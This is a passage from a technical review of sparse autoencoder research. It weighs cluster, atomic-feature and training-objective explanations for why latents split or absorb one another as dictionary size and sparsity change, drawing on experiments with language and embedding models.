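Temperature is the hardest term to match. The sparsity penalty is an obvious but imperfect candidate. $T$ and $\lambda$ both control how strongly a more detailed description is penalized. However, naming a rare cluster takes more information than naming a common one, while the sparsity penalty is the same for rare and common latents with the same activation.

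Another, more direct objection is that latents split even when $\lambda$ stays the same. Bricken and colleagues used one penalty for all three dictionaries they compared, so a falling penalty can't explain why one base64 latent became three. Peng and colleagues also observed splitting in TopK SAEs, which don't need $\lambda$.

The remaining candidate for temperature is dictionary size, with growth acting as cooling. Annealing treats temperature and the number of codevectors as separate controls, but a defender of the cluster view could reply that limiting the number of codevectors works like limiting cooling. Each added codevector lowers the error but increases the information needed to identify which one is used. The reduction in error per unit of added information is an effective temperature, which should generally fall as the dictionary grows. This is the strongest version of the cluster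 view, and it makes testable predictions.

### What the cluster view predicts

If latents behave like codevectors, splits should follow the axis of greatest variance. A researcher could test this by collecting the inputs on which a broad latent fires, finding the axis along which they vary most, and checking whether the narrower latents in the next dictionary differ along that axis. For an SAE, the relevant variance is the part that the active latents don't reconstruct, since changes in a latent's activation already account for variation along its own direction.

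Published examples broadly fit the view that clusters split as dictionaries grow. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The narrower latents had decoder directions close to that of the single latent in the smallest dictionary.

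Under this view, latents should also form a tree, in which every narrow latent descends from one broad latent. The evidence supports this prediction less well. Besides the merging that Bricken and colleagues saw, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest.

Neither finding rules out clustering, because the best clusterings at successive sizes need not form a tree. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the best two clusters meet at one half and the best three meet at one third and two thirds, so the middle cluster takes points from both of the original two. The findings do count against the stronger claim that dictionary growth is a sequence of splits.

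A third prediction is that some dictionary sizes are more natural than others, just as annealing has plateaus between splits. Rose treats the clusterings on these plateaus as solutions at different scales and suggests choosing between them by their performance on data outside the training set. In a dictionary, a plateau would have to appear within a family of latents. For example, the number of San Francisco latents might stay at two over a wide range of dictionary sizes while other families divided. Each family has its own variances, so one family could split at a size in the middle of another's plateau. On this view, no size is canonical for the whole model, but some ranges are better supported than others for a particular family.

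The San Francisco latents show no sign of a plateau. Their number grew from one to two to eleven, roughly in proportion to the number of live latents in the three dictionaries (about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million). One family at three sizes is too little evidence to reject the prediction, since a plateau could lie between the sizes tested or beyond them.

If the data determine a natural dictionary size, that size should also be similar across training methods. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measures how well latents match concepts that people labelled in photographs. On embeddings from the image model DINOv2, the score for BatchTopK SAEs peaked sharply at 512 latents, while the score for TopK SAEs kept rising up to about 2,048. The best size therefore depended on the type of SAE as well as on the data, although this score measures agreement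 with human labels and does not detect plateaus directly.

### When several latents fire together

Hard clustering assigns each point to one cluster, while an SAE represents a point as a sum of several latents. Suppose a model represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes. Clustering needs 100 codevectors to represent every combination exactly, but an SAE needs 20 latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time.

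The cluster of blue objects varies a lot because it contains every shape, and k-means can reduce that variance only by dividing the cluster. An SAE can keep its "blue" latent whole and add shape latents that fire alongside it. A large variance therefore suggests that another latent would be useful, but not that the existing one will split. Templeton and colleagues give a similar example, in which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

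Clustering also can't keep a parent and child active on the same input. A new codevector for potatoes takes the potato examples away from the codevector for food. An SAE can let both latents fire. When it doesn't, the result is feature absorption, which is where SAEs most resemble clustering. This fits the finding by Chanin and colleagues that sparser dictionaries show more absorption, since having fewer active latents brings an SAE closer to clustering, where only one codevector is active per input. The cluster view may therefore explain absorption better than it explains splitting.

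Allowing only one active unit would not guarantee cleaner concepts either. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that individual neurons could still respond to unrelated things. They explain this with a toy model in which four features never occur together and each predicts a different next token. With a single neuron, the average loss is about 0.8 if it fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. This calculation uses the loss for predicting tokens, and the squared error used to train SAEs doesn't necessarily create the same incentive. However, a clustering with too few codevectors must still group different things together.

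### Why adding latents is different from cooling

Training an SAE at a fixed size resembles k-means, which Rose calls a "zero temperature" method. A TopK SAE, for example, makes a hard choice of latents from the start of training. Training a series of larger dictionaries is therefore more like solving a series of k-means problems with more codevectors each time. If researchers train each dictionary from scratch, no latent in a larger one descends from a latent in a smaller one, and they identify "splits" by comparing the dictionaries afterwards.

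Adding codevectors and cooling can even split clusters in opposite orders. In one example, two clusters are very far apart. The common one holds 99% of the data, at ±1 from its centre, and the rare one holds 1%, at ±5. With one codevector at each centre, the average squared error is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 25 = 1.24$.

| | Common cluster | Rare cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 25 |
| Critical temperature | 2 | 50 |
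| Error saved by a third codevector | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Extra information, in bits per data point | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Error saved per bit | 1 | 25 |

Cooling splits the rare cluster first, at $T = 50$, and the common one only at $T = 2$. If we instead allow a third codevector and minimise the error, it goes to the common cluster, because splitting that cluster removes 0.99 of the error instead of 0.25. The rare cluster would get it only if its variance were above 99.

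The order changes because the two methods limit different things. Annealing penalizes information, and distinguishing the two halves of the rare cluster requires an extra bit for only 1% of the points. The cluster's share of the data reduces the benefit and the penalty equally, so it doesn't affect when the cluster splits. Under a limit on the number of codevectors, either split adds one codevector, however often the model uses it, so the cluster's share still matters. Dictionary size is a limit of this second kind, so the effective temperature from the strongest version of the view does not determine which latents split first.

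An SAE might split neither cluster if both vary along the same axis, each centre lies in its own direction, and two latents can fire at once. One latent can represent the lower end of the common cluster and another the lower end of the rare one. A third latent, pointing along the shared axis, can fire at strength 2 for the upper end of the common cluster and 10 for the upper end of the rare one. These three latents reconstruct all four positions exactly, whereas clustering needs four codevectors.

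These calculations also assume that training finds the best possible dictionary, which it may not. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, and in most settings made some of the features children of others. In theory, the best solution for a single parent and child merges the two. None of the 200 runs produced a merge, and none recovered all the features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical feature had no latent pointing close to its direction.

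Splits appeared in five of the 20 runs with 512 latents and in none of the 180 with 256. Plascencia counts a split when two latents closely match the same true feature, so these splits are duplicates rather than divisions of a broad concept. The experiment used a single older SAE design, and in some settings about eight features were active at once, so other dictionaries may come closer to the best solution. The experiment still shows that a correct theorem about the minimum of the loss can fail to predict what training produces.

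A researcher could make the analogy more exact by adding a temperature to dictionary learning itself. *Sparse Linear Regression with Constraints* (2023) does this for the related problem of explaining data as a sum of a few selected variables, and derives critical temperatures. Those temperatures come from that problem's own free energy, so we can't assume that $T = 2\Lambda_{\max}$ applies to sums of latents.

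The thresholds of an annealed dictionary might not be easy to calculate, either. *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (2016) applies annealing to problems in which several controllers act on different information. In the cases tested, the transitions were discontinuous, and the usual derivation of a critical temperature requires continuous transitions.

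### How common a concept must be to gain a latent

The difference between cooling and adding latents can be tested. If a dictionary's limited size determines which concepts get latents, a concept's overall frequency should strongly affect whether it gets one. Templeton and colleagues examined this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt containing each concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the final token. The model then wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

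The more often a concept occurred, the more likely it was to have its own latent. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is roughly one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to inclusion nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. The team estimates that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

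Frequency would still matter under cooling, because a rare concept adds more to the variance of its broad cluster when it makes up a larger share of that cluster. But the relevant frequency would be the concept's frequency within the cluster, and Templeton and colleagues found similar thresholds of overall frequency in all four categories. That is closer to what we would expect if concepts competed for a limited number of latents. They did not compare concepts of equal frequency but different variance, so variance may also matter.

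The frequencies are approximate because the team counted words in a sample resembling the SAE's training data, so the count for the element lead can include other uses of "lead". The SAE's data closely resembled the data used to train Claude, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency on the dictionary from its effect on the model.

A missing latent also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Combinations of broader latents may represent the others.

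Later work on images also found that rare concepts are difficult to match. For example, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, none of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed the right colour. Matching scores in the same paper rose steadily with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match. A rise in the number of matched concepts is therefore weak evidence of better coverage unless the researcher subtracts the score from untrained SAEs.

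Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a formal account of why frequency matters. They treat training as a decision about how many latents, $n_i$, to give each feature $i$, and minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = M$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. In the simplest case, a feature has a loss of 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one. Giving it a latent then saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of size $M$ contains the $M$ most common features. The two-cluster example follows the same rule, since the third codevector goes wherever frequency times error saved is greatest.

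The same rule can leave rare features without latents even in a very large dictionary. If a common feature varies continuously, like a position on a circle, many latents can divide it into ever smaller arcs, and each may reduce the loss more than a latent for a rare feature would. In one simulation with a single such common feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents had latents for only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not establish whether real SAEs behave this way. Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy separate dimensions, which excludes absorption.

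Competition for places in the dictionary is compatible with a weaker cluster view, in which a larger dictionary is just a clustering with more codevectors. On this view, common latents should be among the first to split, because when clusters have similar variance, an extra codevector reduces total error most in the most populous one.

Peng and colleagues found the reverse. In dictionaries trained on two text-embedding models, the latents that fired most often were more likely to have a close match in every larger dictionary. When a latent that persisted in this way was paired at random with one that did not, the persistent latent fired more often in 80% to 92% of pairs, at dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536. Some latents may have failed to persist because training is unstable. Only 54.5% of the latents in one 32,768-latent dictionary had a match in another of the same size trained from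 a different random seed, not much more than the 48.5% that persisted across sizes.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with k-means on about 90 million texts, using up to 131,072 clusters or latents. As the number of clusters rose, the clusters became smaller throughout. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added a long tail of narrow ones. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since dividing a fixed set of texts among more clusters must reduce their average size. The average activity per latent also falls in an SAE if dictionary size grows faster than $k$. But the average could fall even if a larger SAE replaced all the broad latents with narrow ones. The broad latents' persistence is difficult to explain if dictionary growth only divides existing clusters.

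## The view that larger dictionaries recover a fixed set of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that broad latents persist because there is a fixed set of features, which they call atoms, and a larger dictionary keeps the common atoms while adding rarer ones. In their view, a broad latent splits as the dictionary grows only if it was a blend of several atoms or the SAE allowed too few latents to fire at once.

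### One dictionary behind every representation

The theory starts from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis, the widely held idea that language models represent concepts as directions. Let $f(x)$ be the model's representation of an input $x$. The postulate is that

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

for every input. The columns of $A$ are $M^*$ atomic directions of length one, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each atom is present. No strength is negative, and at most $k^*$ of them are above zero on any input. The stars distinguish these numbers from the dictionary size $M$ and the number $k$ of latents that a researcher lets fire. Nobody knows $M^*$ or $k^*$. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same three researchers show that $M^*$ could be exponentially large in the number of neurons, even if later layers must be able to read each feature linearly.

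The atomic dictionary must also be well behaved, in the sense that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$

$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad\text{whenever } v \text{ has at most } 2k^* \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

Two descriptions that each use at most $k^*$ atoms can differ in at most $2k^*$ places. The condition therefore guarantees that different descriptions give different vectors, so the vector determines which atoms are present.

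Peng and colleagues use this postulate to prove that the atomic dictionary is unique for its size and number of active latents. The proof assumes that every set of $k^*$ atoms occurs together, at strengths varied enough that they do not all lie in a few lower-dimensional slices. Suppose that another well-behaved dictionary also reproduces every representation exactly. It cannot do so with fewer than $k^*$ active latents per input. If it matches the atomic dictionary in both size and number of active latents, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it has even one latent fewer than $M^*$, some inputs need at least $2k^*$ active latents.

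The last of these results is the hardest to prove. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the latents that reconstruct it in the other dictionary. They show that if the other dictionary always used fewer than $2k^*$ latents, every atom could be paired with a different latent, so that dictionary would have at least $M^*$ latents after all.

They illustrate the pressure towards atomic features with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree on its own, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is then no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description of a tree alone is longer.

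The theorem covers fewer oversized dictionaries than it may seem to, because it applies only to well-behaved ones. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", where the third direction is the sum of the first two, scaled to length one, is not well behaved, because some combination of the three cancels to zero. SAE training does not enforce that condition, so a very large SAE might still learn all three.

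### Why common atoms should come first

Any SAE that researchers can train probably has far fewer latents than the model has atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries with $M < M^*$. They assume that $k^*$ latents can fire and that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size. They also assume that no atom always accompanies another and that the strengths vary over their whole range.

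Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(M)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $M$ most common. The dictionary is then guaranteed to recover every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(M)$$

An atom is recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ does not depend on the dictionary size, but it is larger when the match must be closer.

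The argument starts with a dictionary of the $M$ most common atoms. Its error is at most proportional to $T(M)$, so any near-optimal dictionary must also have a small error, and must therefore accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain a common atom. Peng and colleagues show that for each frequent combination of atoms, a single set of latents must then span almost the same space. A common atom belongs to many such combinations that share nothing else, and the latent that belongs to all the corresponding sets recovers that atom.

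The guarantee covers only a small part of a large dictionary. If the $i$-th most common atom has a prevalence proportional to $i^{-2}$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the dictionary size $M$. Expanding the dictionary 256-fold, from 512 latents to 131,072, would then raise that number only 16-fold. Results in simulations were much better than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active at a time. When $k$ was eight and prevalence fell moderately steeply, 94% to 96% of latents had a match in every larger dictionary, based on when they fired.

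These results seem hard to reconcile with the failed recoveries that Plascencia reports, which also occurred in 3,300 further runs with a more usual training method. The results differ partly because Plascencia's SAEs used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit on active latents. In the setting without parents and children, an average input contained about eight features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents. The recovery principle does not cover such a dictionary, however low its error. Plascencia's data also had only 64 dimensions, so the limit on active latents may not explain the whole difference.

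### Parents and children in the same dictionary

A child feature appears only when its parent does, which breaks one of the assumptions above. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent that fires on nearly the same inputs as the parent and one for each child.

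The theorem guarantees when these latents fire but not their exact directions. Write $a_p$ and $a_c$ for the directions of parent and child, and $z_p$ and $z_c$ for their strengths. For any number $s$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + s z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - s\,a_p)$$

If $s$ is positive, both latents fire on the same inputs as before, although the child's direction has changed. Absorption is the case $s = -1$, where the child's latent includes the whole parent direction and the parent's latent fires with strength $z_p - z_c$, which is zero when the two strengths are equal.

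The theorem avoids absorption by assuming that the strengths vary freely, so the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. When it is, an absorbed parent latent would need a negative value, which an SAE cannot produce. Whether parents and children can coexist in a real dictionary depends partly on how their strengths vary, and Dorrell argues that the training objective works against their coexistence.

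Peng and colleagues use pets to show how a parent could disappear and return. In their example, "pet", "cat" and "dog" are atoms at right angles, and every input is either a cat or a dog, with "pet" and the matching animal atom both at strength 1.

| Latents for the family | Directions learned | Latent that fires on both animals | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | the only latent | 0.5 |
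| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | none | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | pet | 0 |

A molecule is a learned direction that combines several atoms. With two latents, feature splitting leaves one molecule for each animal and no latent that detects pets in general. With three, the general pet latent can return.

However, the third latent does not reduce the error in this version of the example, and it makes two latents fire instead of one. It becomes useful when the strengths vary. For a text with "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at 0.2, the "pet + cat" molecule alone leaves a squared error of 0.32, while separate latents leave no error. Both latents must be able to fire together, so a larger dictionary may not restore the parent latent if $k$ is too small.

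### Persistence across sizes and training data

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These embedding models turn a whole text into a single vector, usually so that a search system can compare texts by meaning. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs at nine sizes, doubling from 512 latents to 131,072. They set $k$ to 32 in the four smallest dictionaries, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest.

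The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. Two latents could match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner per comparison. The table gives the latents that had a partner in every larger dictionary.

| Dictionary size | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
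| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

The number of persistent latents grows at each step, as the theory predicts, while their share of the dictionary rises and then falls. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations gives slightly lower shares at 4,096 latents (59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron).

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that occur often in both. Peng and colleagues compared 16,384-latent dictionaries trained on the full collection, on datasets built from Wikipedia, on datasets without it, and on two random groups of datasets. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%). Principal components are a weak baseline, because those with nearly equal variance can rotate into one another after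 a small change in the data. The link with prevalence is more informative. In random pairings of a shared latent with an unshared one, the shared latent was more common 84% to 93% of the time, measuring each latent's frequency in the collection where it was rarer.

The third prediction is that large dictionaries recover broad and narrow features together. To test it, Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the single latent that detected it best on half the data, then computed its F1 score on the other half. F1 is high only if the latent fires on most members of the category and on little else. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. Part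 of the rise may come from having more latents to choose from. No dictionary reliably detected continents from city names until the researchers put each name into a question, such as which continent the city is in.

They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary directly for parent and child features and found 114,762 pairs. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Clustering could not produce such pairs. But a pair could qualify even if the parent fired on only somewhat more than 70% of the child's texts, so the count does not rule out partial absorption.

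### The parent that came back

The clearest case of a parent disappearing and returning involves words that begin with "a". Peng and colleagues took the latent that best detected these words in each Gemini dictionary and measured how many words it caught in several subgroups:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
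| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" caught most of the missing words, and the direction of each contained a sizeable part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, the broad latent caught nearly all the words again, and the narrow latents remained. The broad latent's coverage fell and rose in the same way for several other letters.

The largest dictionary had a $k$ of 128, while the one with 2,048 latents had a $k$ of 32, so they differed in more than size. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller dictionaries with $k$ set to 128, the dip disappeared and the broad latent was never lost. They conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of feature splitting. This fits the atomic theory, but it removes the best evidence that increasing dictionary size alone can restore a parent latent.

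### Choosing how many latents may fire

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested the effect of sparsity on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly, and one with an L0 of 18 still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, with positive components of features that tend to occur together and negative components of those that tend to exclude each other.

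The mixing happens because it lowers the error. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in a simplified setting that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. A researcher who compares SAEs by their error at a given L0 could therefore reject the correct one.

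They then trained 32,768-latent dictionaries on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Dictionaries with an L0 of about 200 were best at detecting known concepts with only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if the result holds more widely, much of the published evidence for splitting comes from dictionaries that were too sparse to separate the features. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, for example, all had an L0 below 45.

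The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, because no latents fired for the rarer features. This may explain why persistence fell in five of six cases when Peng and colleagues set $k$ to 128 in smaller dictionaries. The dependence on size poses a problem for the recovery principle, which assumes that $k$ equals $k^*$ at every size, although their simulations suggest that some mismatch is tolerable.

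Even with the best L0, the 25-latent SAE mixed some of the rarer features into its latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, find that this happens whenever a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models. Some mixing is compatible with the recovery principle, which requires only approximate matches, but it means that a persistent latent may represent one atomic feature together with small parts of others.

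### How far the tests support atoms

A cosine of 0.7 is far too high to arise by chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but it is too loose a criterion to identify an atom. In the pets example, the cosine between "pet" and the "pet + cat" molecule is 0.707, so an equal blend of parent and child would count as a match for the parent. The test based on activations is better because the molecule would not fire on dogs. Under that test, most latents still persisted at 4,096.

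That leaves roughly 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries without a match in at least one larger dictionary. Unstable training explains some of these, since 13% of the Gemini latents had no match even in a dictionary of the same size trained from another random seed. Peng and colleagues suggest that others are molecules. One latent in the smaller Gemini dictionary fired on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers film franchise, and the largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. But they used the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so they could not tell from this analysis whether those latents are molecules too. Without an independent way to recognise an atom, it is too easy to explain every unmatched latent as a molecule.

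The choice of models is a more serious limitation. An embedding model's output summarises a whole text, while the inner layers of a chat model hold a separate vector for each token, including information used to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those inner layers next. Existing evidence from those layers is less favourable, because Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues would attribute this to sparsity. They predict that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse, and that the San Francisco latents have similar directions because each is a molecule containing the same atom for the area. Retraining those dictionaries with a lower sparsity penalty would test this.

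The postulate may also be wrong. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a LessWrong post, argues that the strongest versions of the idea are probably untrue and that the field accepted a vague hypothesis too readily. Some concepts appear to form continuous curves instead of separate directions. Peng and colleagues reply that separate atoms can produce curves. They took twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary, and their activations alone arranged the days of the year in a circle. But a dictionary that had cut a continuous circle into twelve arcs could give the same picture, so the result shows only that separate atoms and continuous curves are compatible.

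### Where atoms and clusters predict different things

Agreement between dictionaries trained on different texts is weaker evidence against clustering than it appears, because a codevector may move only a little when the mix of texts changes. If dogs make up half of the pets in one collection and nine tenths in another, the two codevectors for pets still have a cosine of 0.91 and would easily pass the test for agreement.

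The directions of related narrow latents distinguish the two views better. If latents represent clusters, the codevectors within one broad group should become more alike as the clusters divide more finely, because they all contain whatever the group has in common. If latents represent atoms, they should become less alike, because once the parent has its own latent, its children no longer need to include the shared part. Among the Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. This favours the atomic view, although $k$ also doubled between those two dictionaries.

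The views also differ on what happens when $k$ rises and the dictionary size stays the same. Hard clustering has no equivalent of $k$. On the atomic view, if the old $k$ was too low, raising it should restore broad latents that splitting had removed. This happened with the "a" words, and repeating the experiment on the inner layers of a language model would require only a few dictionaries of one size.

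## The view that the training objective produces splitting and absorption

The cluster view and the atomic view both trace splitting to the structure of a model's activations. Splitting could instead come from the SAE's training loss. That loss rewards sparsity, and an SAE can often become sparser by dropping a broad latent, even when the model represents the broad feature cleanly.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

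In a simple example, a parent feature is active on 10% of inputs and a child feature is active on 2%, always together with the parent. Their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The model then keeps the two features completely separate, and an SAE with two latents could do the same. Its parent latent would fire on 10% of inputs and its child latent on 2%, so their total activity would average 0.12 per input.

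If the child's latent points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the whole vector by itself on inputs with both features, while the parent latent stays off. That vector is the diagonal of a unit square, so the child's latent must fire at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

| Coding | Activity with the parent alone (8% of inputs) | Activity with both (2% of inputs) | Average activity |
|---|---|---|---|
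| Separate latents | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.12 |
| Absorption | 1 | 1.41 | 0.108 |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Absorption reduces the sparsity term by $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, on every input that contains the child, however common the parent is. Absorption therefore gives a lower total loss even when the sparsity penalty has a very small weight.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this. They define a family of SAEs in which a number between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent includes. Increasing that number always lowers the total activity and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. (They let the child's decoder direction grow longer as it takes in the parent, so in this example the activity would fall all the way to 0.10.) Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only SAEs within this family, so it does not show that the best possible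 dictionary shows absorption.

In the two-feature example, no dictionary of any size can reconstruct the inputs exactly with less total activation than absorption, provided that decoder directions have length one and the decoder offset is zero. Under these conditions, the length of a reconstruction can't exceed its total activation. Exact reconstruction therefore needs a total activation of at least 1 for the parent alone and at least 1.41 for the pair, and absorption achieves both minimums. The argument doesn't carry over as neatly to real inputs, which contain many features at once.

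The hierarchy matters because the child never appears without the parent, so a latent that combines the two can replace the child's latent. Two features that also occur separately would need a third latent for the combination. Chanin and colleagues saw this difference in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four exactly. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and still learned the two unrelated features exactly.

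Less tidy data weakened absorption without removing it. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent fired at 0.22 on a typical input with both features and did not fire when the parent was weak. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so reducing activity doesn't directly lower its loss. Absorption helps only by freeing one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else. If $k$ is large enough for every feature on the input, coding the features separately reconstructs the input just as well. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, a related type that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. But they allowed an average of two latents per input, and the probabilities they chose imply an average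 of 2.14 active features, so there were too few latents to code every feature separately. The role of this shortage is consistent with the experiment in which Peng and colleagues brought back the latent for words beginning with "a" by raising $k$. With a penalty on activity, by contrast, firing the parent latent adds to the loss no matter how many other latents may fire.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

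To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a feature whose correct value they know for every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token, because they could label it for the model's whole vocabulary. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word, and collected the activations at that word. For each letter they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. If the probe detects the letter in a word that the SAE's latent misses, the model's activations contained that information.

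They applied this test to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The measurement has to separate absorption from harmless splitting. The team starts with the latent that best predicts the letter and adds others as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so a pair of latents for upper-case and lower-case "l" counts as a split instead of a failure. They then collect the words that all these latents miss but the probe gets right. For each word, they estimate how much switching off each active latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct letter. A miss counts as absorption if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.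 The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right.

An absorbing latent can make up for a small component along the probe direction by firing strongly, so even a cosine threshold as low as 0.025 can be reasonable. The latent for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as the main latent usually does.

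No SAE latent matched the probes. In sparser dictionaries, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and in denser dictionaries the reverse was true. Absorption appeared in all three language models, and Shi and colleagues put the highest average rate at about 0.35, in large, sparse dictionaries. At that rate, absorption makes the letter latents miss about a third of the words the probe can classify. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is not enough to solve the problem.

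The method probably misses some cases because it ignores words on which several latents share the parent's direction, or on which the parent latent fires weakly instead of turning off. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers, and switching off latents at the original word has no effect. Later versions avoid this problem by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure of this kind that also counts partial absorption, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

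A harder problem is that the direction a probe finds may not be a unit in the model's own representation, even if it predicts the first letter. If the model stored "short" as a single direction that already included some of the S direction, the latent for "short" would describe the model correctly, but the experiment would still record absorption. Switching the latent off shows that its S component affects the model's answer, but that would be true either way. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SAE latents are unreliable detectors than that the SAE has distorted the model's features.

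### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption increases with dictionary size, but small dictionaries mix correlated features, a fault known as hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to the squared error, which an SAE can lower by adding parts of the features it leaves out to the latents it has.

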